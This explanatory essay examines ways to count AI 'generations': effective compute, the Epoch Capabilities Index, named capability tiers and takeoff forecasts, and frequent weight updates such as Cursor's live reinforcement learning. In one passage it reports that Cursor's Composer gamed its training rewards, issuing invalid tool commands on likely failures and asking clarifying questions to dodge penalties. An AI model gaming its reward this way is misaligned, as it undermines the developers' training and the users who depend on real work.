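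The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the exam results, and Greenblatt gives it "huge error bars". The exams are more relevant than brains or Go because they test the same kind of system that the forecast is about. But they cover school and university subjects at or below the level of good students, while the estimate is for research skill beyond that of the best humans. Greenblatt is also unsure how useful such skill would be, since in some fields being far better than the best human may add little.

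The translation also holds only for gains from software. Greenblatt notes that when a company trains with ten times as much compute, the resulting model is larger and takes about three times as much computing power to run. On the same chips, the company could run only a third as many copies. After an equal jump from better software, it could run three times as many. Both jumps would count as one tenfold generation, but they would leave the company with very different numbers of AI researchers.

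### Gains that need little training compute

Some improvements barely change $C$. To put them on the same scale, researchers calculate a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute that went into the improved model, and $C'$ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to match its score.

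*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to the techniques of the time. One example was Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, while the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than their own experiments, so many of their figures are only lower bounds.

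The gains were also often narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its ability to follow instructions as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 3,900, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Other techniques required more computing power during use instead of during training. Having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model pick the best was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing power.

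Reasoning models are a more recent and more general case. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Its researchers fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute would have produced o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times what GPT-4o had used. The gains were also around tenfold on two mathematics tests, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the compute of the original model. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave estimates between 1 and 100 times, again centred on about 10.

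Introducing reasoning training therefore counts as about one generation on these tests under the effective-compute rule with $k = 10$, but as none under the pretraining rule if o1 was built on GPT-4o.

Thinking time complicates this count. For Claude, about half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer, which made it produce 10 to 20 times as much text. If a forecaster doesn't fix how much computing power a model may use on each answer, a company could start a new generation just by letting the same model use more.

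The count also depends on the task. About 10 percent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Models that were a generation ahead at mathematics were barely ahead on GeoBench, in which a model has to guess a photograph's location.

### Problems with the measure

Compute is a physical quantity, but software efficiency is a comparison between two models that perform equally well, so it depends on which tasks are used to judge performance. This choice and the scarcity of data make $S$ very hard to estimate. Epoch AI collected published estimates of how fast pretraining software improves, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The overall best guess there, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. If training compute grows by half an OOM a year, a tenfold generation takes 8 months at the best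 guess, 15 months at the low end of the interval and five and a half months at the high end. Two forecasters who agree on every model a company released could therefore disagree by a factor of almost three about how many generations had passed.

The formula also assumes that a software improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, gives evidence against this. It compares the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolating the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, but this figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation spans a much wider range than the experiments did.

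If much of software progress works like this, then $S$ partly depends on $C$. Much of the past gain in efficiency would have come from larger training runs, which increased the benefit of a few old inventions. A company improving its software with a fixed supply of chips might then gain effective compute more slowly than the historical rate suggests. Epoch AI considers this slowdown plausible but not established, partly because automated researchers might find ways around it.

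Better data may explain an even larger share of the progress, but distillation complicates the measurement of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Making DistilBERT required training the teacher first, so the gain is weak evidence of how little compute a company would need to train a model better than any existing one.

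The definition is hardest to apply to a new paradigm. Epoch AI points out that a very large compute-equivalent gain can refer to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text. Forethought allows for a paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". Taken literally, the definition rules this out, because older methods would need more compute to match a better model, which means effective compute has gone up. If older methods couldn't match the new model with any amount of compute, its effective compute would be infinite, and so would the number of generations since the last model.

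One option is to restart the scale, with the first model of the new paradigm as the baseline. The formula then works again for later models, but it can't measure the shift itself. The forecaster would have to count the shift as one generation by assumption, even though it could be the largest single improvement in the forecast.

### Counting in index points

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project responded to some of these problems by replacing effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the default measure in its forecasting model's charts. Epoch AI calculates the index, a measure of general ability, from many benchmarks. The forecasters explained that effective compute needs an underlying measure of capability anyway, and that they increasingly doubted that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do. They put the frontier at 161 points, growing by 15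 points a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model $m$ has an ability $A_m$ and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (A_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, they could compare an old model with a new one even if the two had never taken the same test.

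For the index, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning by itself, but a ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A ten-point gain would then correspond to tasks roughly four times as long.

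Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute when the software stays the same. The average slope is about 9 index points per OOM, with a range of 7 to 11 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Dividing the index's current growth of 15 points a year by effective compute's growth of 1.2 OOMs a year gives a higher estimate of about 13 points per OOM. A tenfold generation therefore corresponds to about 9 to 13 points.

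If each generation is a gain of ten points, the interval at the current rate is eight months. One can also apply the rule to the past, using scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Starting from GPT-4, a new generation begins with the first model to pass each further ten points:

| First model past the threshold | Release | Index score | Months since previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
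| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 18 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 10 |

All four models are from OpenAI, so the table gives the same count for that company as for the whole industry. The intervals shortened when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

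Some prominent releases do not begin a generation by this rule. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, more than eight points above GPT-4o, but o1-mini had passed the 136-point threshold five months earlier. GPT-5.1 had a new version number but scored slightly below GPT-5. A "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", which Ho and colleagues suggest as a familiar unit for comparing models, is about 24 points. That jump took 29 months, but it would take 19 months at 15 points a year.

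The index handles new paradigms well because it scores models on test results, regardless of how they were trained. It is less helpful with differences between tasks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse at working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models beat the prediction on photographs. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which make up many benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness.

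In the AI Futures Project's model, the number of generations is the same whether they are measured in index points or effective compute. The forecasters assume that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a fixed number of points always corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute. The two counts could differ only if this assumption failed in reality, for example if an invention raised test scores by far more than the assumed line allows.

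Measurement error is large compared with a ten-point generation. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a width of 9.3 points, and every later threshold in the table depends on GPT-4's score. GPT-5.3 Codex passed its threshold by less than a tenth of a point. If its true score is slightly lower than measured, the generation began a month later, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

Noise also makes it hard to tell quickly whether generations are arriving faster. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and could usually detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. During a fast takeoff, an outside observer relying on the index might not learn that the interval between generations had halved until another generation had begun.

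Finally, a past count of generations can change. Epoch AI estimates all scores together, so new results can slightly shift an old model's score even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI also revises its method, and it moved the index to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. A forecaster who defines a generation as ten points has to specify which version of the index they are using.

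## A generation as a named capability tier

A ten-point gain on an index means little without an explanation of what the better model can do. Under the capability-tier rule, a forecaster describes levels of ability in advance, such as the ability to replace a company's programmers, and counts a new generation as starting when an AI first reaches the next level.

### Chalmers's sequence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers analyzes an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Chalmers uses three levels to make this precise. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as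 far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The distance from AI+ to AI++ is enormous, so Chalmers divides it into smaller steps. He calls the first AI+ $\mathrm{AI}_1$ and its creator (human or machine) $\mathrm{AI}_0$, and uses $\delta$ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system $\mathrm{AI}_{n+1}$ is created by $\mathrm{AI}_n$ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least $\delta$. If every system can build the next, and enough steps of $\delta$ add up to superintelligence, then AI++ follows unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

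The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls "the most crucial assumption". The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, $\mathrm{AI}_1$ could be smarter than its makers and still be unable to improve on itself by another $\delta$.

If $\delta$ is 10 percent and superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the sequence needs 49 generations starting from a human creator. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent and so on, so no system ever exceeds the starting point by more than about 21 percent. Only the first gain is as large as $\delta$, so there is only one generation in Chalmers's sense, however many systems follow.

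The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers concedes that the argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The sequence does not fix how long a generation takes. In Chalmers's example, each system needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process before then.

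In Chalmers's sequence, each system must meet a threshold and come from the system before it. A model that human researchers built after the arrival of $\mathrm{AI}_1$ would not belong to the sequence, even if it were more intelligent. Recent forecasts define a generation only by what the AI can do, regardless of who or what built it.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has five named levels. Several refer to research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

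| Level | What the AI can do | How the forecasters make this exact |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Using 5% of the company's compute, it gets as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate all AI R&D, making human researchers obsolete | It is also an Automated Coder. Using 1% of the compute, its research taste is as good as if every human researcher matched the company's best |
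| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | It has the same compute budgets and must also be an Automated Coder |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
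| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do 95% of remote jobs at that level, given the same resources and preparation |

All these comparisons imagine someone dropping the AI into the present day. This keeps the standard fixed while real companies reorganise themselves around AI.

Two of the levels depend on a gap between humans. The forecasters measure skill as $s$, the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, and require

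$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Since $s_{\text{median}}$ is zero, the AI has to be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the company's best researcher. If that researcher is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the Superintelligent AI Researcher is 9.3 above it. Only about one person in $10^{20}$ would be that good, and far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the forecasters imagine drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths.

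The gap can also be expressed as the value researchers get from the same experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that the best researchers have about 4 times the research taste of the median, so they get about 4 times as much value. If taste grows by a constant factor with each standard deviation, the Superintelligent AI Researcher gets 16 times as much value as the best human and 64 times as much as the median.

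This makes the level depend on who works at the company. If the best researcher were only twice as good as the median, an AI would need to be 4 times as good as the best. A company could make the level easier to reach by replacing its weaker researchers with stronger ones. For Artificial Superintelligence, the forecasters avoid a similar problem by defining the median professional as the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would vary with the size and competence of each profession.

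A level can keep its name while its definition changes. In the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it had human researchers. The December 2025 version requires neither the speed nor the number of copies, so an AI could meet the later definition and fall well short of the earlier one. The Automated Coder replaced the earlier "superhuman coder", which had the same two requirements.

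### Turning levels into intervals

A list of levels doesn't show how far apart they are in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated this for *AI 2027* in two steps. They first estimated how long the company's human researchers would need to get from one level to the next with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI. They then used the progress multiplier to shorten that time.

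In an interview for episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland gave the example of a step that would take humans alone three years. If AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. Lifland explained that dividing by the multiplier is valid because it compares humans with and without AI at the same stage of research, when both face the same diminishing returns.

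In practice the multiplier rises along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it grows exponentially between the values they assigned to the two levels. If it rises by the same factor with each human-only year of progress, the calendar time is

$$t = \frac{H}{\ln(m_B/m_A)}\left(\frac{1}{m_A}-\frac{1}{m_B}\right)$$

where $H$ is the human-only time and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the multipliers at the start and end. For example, 19 human-only years with a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250 take 0.3 calendar years. The forecast's median estimates were:

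| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to Superintelligent AI Researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher to Artificial Superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The median time for the whole sequence was about one year, for research that would take humans more than a century. The final step needs by far the most research but takes the least time, about two months.

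The 19 years follow from the gap in the definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done raises AI skill by the same factor. They estimated that humanity would need 10 years of research to automate the company's median researcher and another 5 to match its best, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The gap to the next level is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, a difference of about 19 years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

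The multipliers have little evidence behind them. To estimate the effect of a Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed the ways it could speed up research and multiplied the speedups together, which gave 417. They thought this was too high, and settled on 25 after two other calculations, based partly on small informal surveys, gave 26 and 24. For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, they relied on answers from eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best colleague's research taste instead of the median one's. Two such gaps give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

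The human-only times are even less certain, and Lifland called them the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask about them. A small group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 0.55 years for the step to a Superhuman AI Researcher and one year for the next, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 0.3 years for each.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

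The December 2025 model replaced human-only times with a simulation of the research process that includes growth in the supply of chips, and it forecasts a slower takeoff. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26 percent chance that Artificial Superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 43 percent chance within three.

Lifland raised these chances to 30 and 60 percent after considering what the model leaves out, mainly that AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy. The three-year figure rises more because this automation would matter most when software alone doesn't produce an explosion. On the podcast, Lifland gave a median of about two years for the whole takeoff and an 80th percentile of about ten.

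The ladder has four steps from bottom to top, so a one-year takeoff would average three months per step, a two-year takeoff six months, and a ten-year takeoff two and a half years.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can easily give the wrong interval. Lifland's median date for TED-AI was about three years after his median date for the Automated Coder, but the median time between them was only about 1.25 years. Such a difference can arise with just three equally likely futures, in which the Automated Coder arrives in two, five or nine years and TED-AI follows one, six or one year later, respectively. The median arrival times are five years for the Automated Coder and ten for TED-AI, yet the median gap is one year. A few very long gaps can push back the later median date without affecting the typical gap.

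AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

By August the dates had moved slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecast, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. In three quarters of the simulations, Halstead also capped the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, because the AI Futures Project's model still omitted the automation of chip research and production.

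The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. Since a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, the new forecast puts two capability-tier generations before the end of 2027.

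### Problems with fixed levels

Named levels directly describe what changes from one generation to the next. They also still work after a new paradigm, when a forecaster may be unable to calculate effective compute. The drawback is that whoever writes the list of levels decides how many generations there will be.

A takeoff from Automated Coder to Artificial Superintelligence contains four steps, whether it lasts six months or twenty years. *AI 2027*'s forecast had three steps between its coding level and superintelligence. The later ladder has four because the forecasters added TED-AI, without predicting any additional progress. Chalmers names a single step from AI+ to AI++, which takes 49 generations in the worked example above. Forecasters therefore set the number of generations of this kind when they define the levels, and predict only when the AI will reach each one.

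The steps also differ greatly in size, from 4 to 95 years of human research in the 2025 forecast. A company could improve its models enormously between two levels without starting a new generation, and with the multiplier at 250 or more it might then pass the next level within weeks.

A single model can therefore cross two levels. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher. This could happen if research taste is easier to learn than people expect, or if training in coding carries over to it. Crossing two levels at once becomes more likely later in the takeoff. If a company deploys a new model every three months but needs only two months to get from a Superintelligent AI Researcher to superintelligence, the next model it deploys may be far beyond superintelligence.

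Several models in a row can also fail to reach a new tier. In August 2026 the forecasters still expected the first Automated Coder to come later, so by this ladder, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Mythos Preview, and all earlier models had not begun a generation.

The levels are defined as if abilities will arrive in roughly the order listed, but they may not. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If taste kept improving faster than coding, an AI could choose experiments better than any human while still needing people for a small part of the programming. It wouldn't qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires full automation of coding, or as any other generation.

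The levels near the top raise the same problem on a larger scale, since they require an AI to be good at virtually everything. Chalmers points out that an explosion in one ability spreads to another only if the two are correlated, and that correlations found among humans need not hold for machines. An AI might become far better at programming without becoming any wiser. In its model, the AI Futures Project estimates general ability from ability at AI research, a translation it calls very rough.

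It may also be hard to tell when an AI has reached a level. Nobody can put an AI into a version of the company that has never used one, so forecasters look for something measurable that should coincide with the level. At first they used METR's time horizon. Estimates of the horizon an Automated Coder would need varied widely, and people also disagreed about how the trend would continue. METR calculated that changing one setting, which controls how quickly successive doublings of the horizon become easier, could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

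In August the forecasters added two other indicators, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was about 2 at the time and would be about 20 for an Automated Coder. The three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Uplift is also becoming harder to measure because people no longer want to give up AI for a comparison, as Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, said of METR's attempts.

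### Progress without levels

METR's February 2026 model avoids levels altogether. It tracks $f$, the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute $E$ grows:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+(E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation proceeds. METR assumed that $f$ was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. In the median simulation, $f$ passes 99 percent in 2032.

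A forecaster can still mark off generations on this curve, for instance at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. Each step removes nine tenths of the remaining human work and, according to the formula, takes about $1/v$ orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is between 1.5 and 4.2 under METR's assumptions. Unlike the steps on the ladder, these steps are nearly equal in effective compute, and the series has no end.

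The curve never reaches 100 percent. METR chose this as one of several conservative assumptions, and it also assumed that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for neglect of the others. A company in this model that dismissed all its researchers would make no progress, so neither an Automated Coder nor a Superhuman AI Researcher ever arrives. Yet research output grows to between 300 and 3,000 times its earlier level by 2035 in most simulations. Someone who counted generations by the ladder would record none during that period.

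AI Futures Project uses a similar curve for coding but sets its ceiling at 105 percent by default, so the curve crosses 100 percent at a finite level of ability. METR calls that number somewhat arbitrary. AI Futures Project replies that a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would mean humans always remained better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. That is a reasonable view of the long run, but it doesn't help much with predicting dates, because once AI can do 99 percent of the work, the arrival of the next generation depends on the last few tasks, which forecasters know least about.

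METR's model has 8 settings, while AI Futures Project's has 33. To stay simple, METR's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't represent an AI that speeds up research by choosing much better experiments. METR therefore uses it to forecast when automation arrives, but not how fast takeoff goes afterwards.

### Version names

AI developers give their models numbers and names that look like levels. But each developer chooses its own, and there is no common standard for how much better a model must be to get a new one.

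A model release that changes only the number after the decimal point can be important. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon his forecast requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. (Both figures are for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time.) Other such releases bring no measurable gain, as with GPT-5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

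Whole version numbers are no more consistent. When AI Futures Project updated its forecast in April, it added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It described all three as continuing the same fast trend, although only Gemini 3 has a whole number. By August, Anthropic had given the number 5 to two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

An entirely new name can mark an unusually large gain, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later, though employees probably overestimate the uplift and the first survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. The forecasters corrected for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's long-term trend, and their correction implies that the company would otherwise have taken about a year to reach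 that level. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two names for one underlying model.

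## A generation as any update to the weights

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has its own coding model called Composer. Cursor can replace Composer's weights several times a day without telling users that they have a new model. Under the weight-update rule, each replacement begins a new generation.

Taken literally, this rule could yield many thousands of generations in a single training run, because training adjusts the weights after every batch of examples. A more practical version counts a new generation each time a developer deploys updated weights, either to customers or to its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees heavily used a model that the company called Model 2 and did not intend to release. Anthropic described it as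 one of many exploratory versions that it trains internally. Model 2 counts as a generation under the practical version because employees relied on it, but a version that researchers only test and then shelve does not.

If a company withdraws a faulty checkpoint and restores the previous one, the weights in use change but there is no new model, so it makes sense to count only weights that the company has not deployed before. Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, changes the weights without any training. A forecaster could reasonably leave quantisation out, although rounding can slightly change what a model does.

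The best argument for counting every update as a new generation is that a test result strictly describes only the checkpoint tested. If an evaluator tests a model on Monday and the company deploys new weights on Tuesday, the result applies to Tuesday's model only if the two behave alike. They usually will, but behaviour can change a lot without new pretraining, and Cursor has published examples.

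### Training on live users

Cursor first used near-continuous training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large supply of accepted and rejected suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains the model on them.

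The current model makes suggestions, and the system scores each one. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

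Cursor then adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's suggestion, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

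The average in this formula covers suggestions from the model that Cursor is training. Once the weights change, the old suggestions come from a slightly different model, so Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and collects fresh data. In September 2025, each round of deployment and data collection took one and a half to two hours, which allows 12 to 16 generations a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. These two changes nearly cancel out, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model had mainly learned when to suggest nothing.

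Cursor extended the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests the new checkpoint automatically, and deploys it unless it is significantly worse than the last one. Without pauses, Composer would go through about 1,750 generations a year.

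During this training, Composer twice learned to avoid penalties in ways that Cursor did not want. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases.

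The second problem shows why it can be hard to tell which update began a new generation. Cursor's tests before each deployment look for significant regressions from the previous version, so a slow drift could pass every time. If the share of responses with an edit fell by half a percent per checkpoint, it would fall by 39 percent over a hundred checkpoints, which is about three weeks of updates. Cursor noticed the real decline by monitoring the model over time. The model's behaviour clearly changed without new pretraining, but someone comparing each checkpoint only with the one before might not have seen it.

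### Continual learning

Cursor's schedule is unusual. When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described Tab, most other language model developers gave users a new model only in a named release every few months.

Continual learning, or online learning, means that a model keeps learning after deployment. Kokotajlo, writing with his colleagues at AI Futures Project in December 2025, was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI. He found two of the claimed limits especially plausible, the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that models need, though he saw some progress on both. Cursor's method addresses the first much more than the second. A human programmer can learn from one correction, but Composer needs large batches of interactions because the signal from users is noisy.

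Better models could make the updates less frequent. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often, which would make feedback slower but each piece more informative. The interval between generations could then grow while the models improve faster.

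Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If it updated a separate version for each of a hundred customers, every cycle would produce a hundred new models, although each customer would see only one. A forecaster would have to decide whether to count them all or only the successive updates to one version.

### Updates of very different sizes

Cursor's results suggest how small a generation can be under the weight-update rule. Through live training, Cursor increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that users kept by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. If this took 50 checkpoints, each one increased the share of kept edits by less than 0.05 percent on average.

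Under this definition, the size of an update doesn't matter. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and improved the later version with more training on harder tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That model will count as one generation when Cursor deploys it, the same as a five-hour adjustment to Composer.

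A company can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares coding models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65 at its extra-high reasoning setting in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. But Composer 2.5 outperformed GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 used a lower reasoning setting or ran in Cursor's command-line tool. The reasoning setting and the tool affected which model ranked higher, but under the weight-update rule GPT-5.5 was the same generation throughout.

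Counting every weight update as a generation can give arbitrary results. Suppose a company wants its coding agent to remember the conventions of a large project. It could train the model on the project every night, which would produce 365 generations a year, or it could have the agent keep notes in a file and read them before each task, which would produce none. The agent might be equally useful either way.

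Counting every change to the whole system, including its prompts, tools and settings, would create other problems. A user who selected longer reasoning would start a new generation, and two people using the same product at the same moment could have different counts.

### One cycle of amplification and distillation

Another approach is to group many small updates into larger steps. Iterated distillation and amplification, the procedure in *AI 2027*, already has a natural unit:

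$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(M_n)\big)$$

The company uses extra computing power to get better answers, then trains the next model on them. Each full cycle counts as one generation.

Suppose $M_0$ solves 40 percent of a set of problems in one attempt, and 70 percent when the company runs it 100 times per problem and keeps the best answer. The company then trains $M_1$ on those answers, and $M_1$ solves 65 percent in one attempt. The new generation begins with $M_1$, which is slightly less capable than the amplified $M_0$ but takes far less compute to run. The company can then amplify $M_1$ and perhaps reach 85 percent. Most of the gain in ability comes during amplification, when the weights stay fixed. Distillation reduces the compute needed to use that ability, which makes it practical to amplify again.

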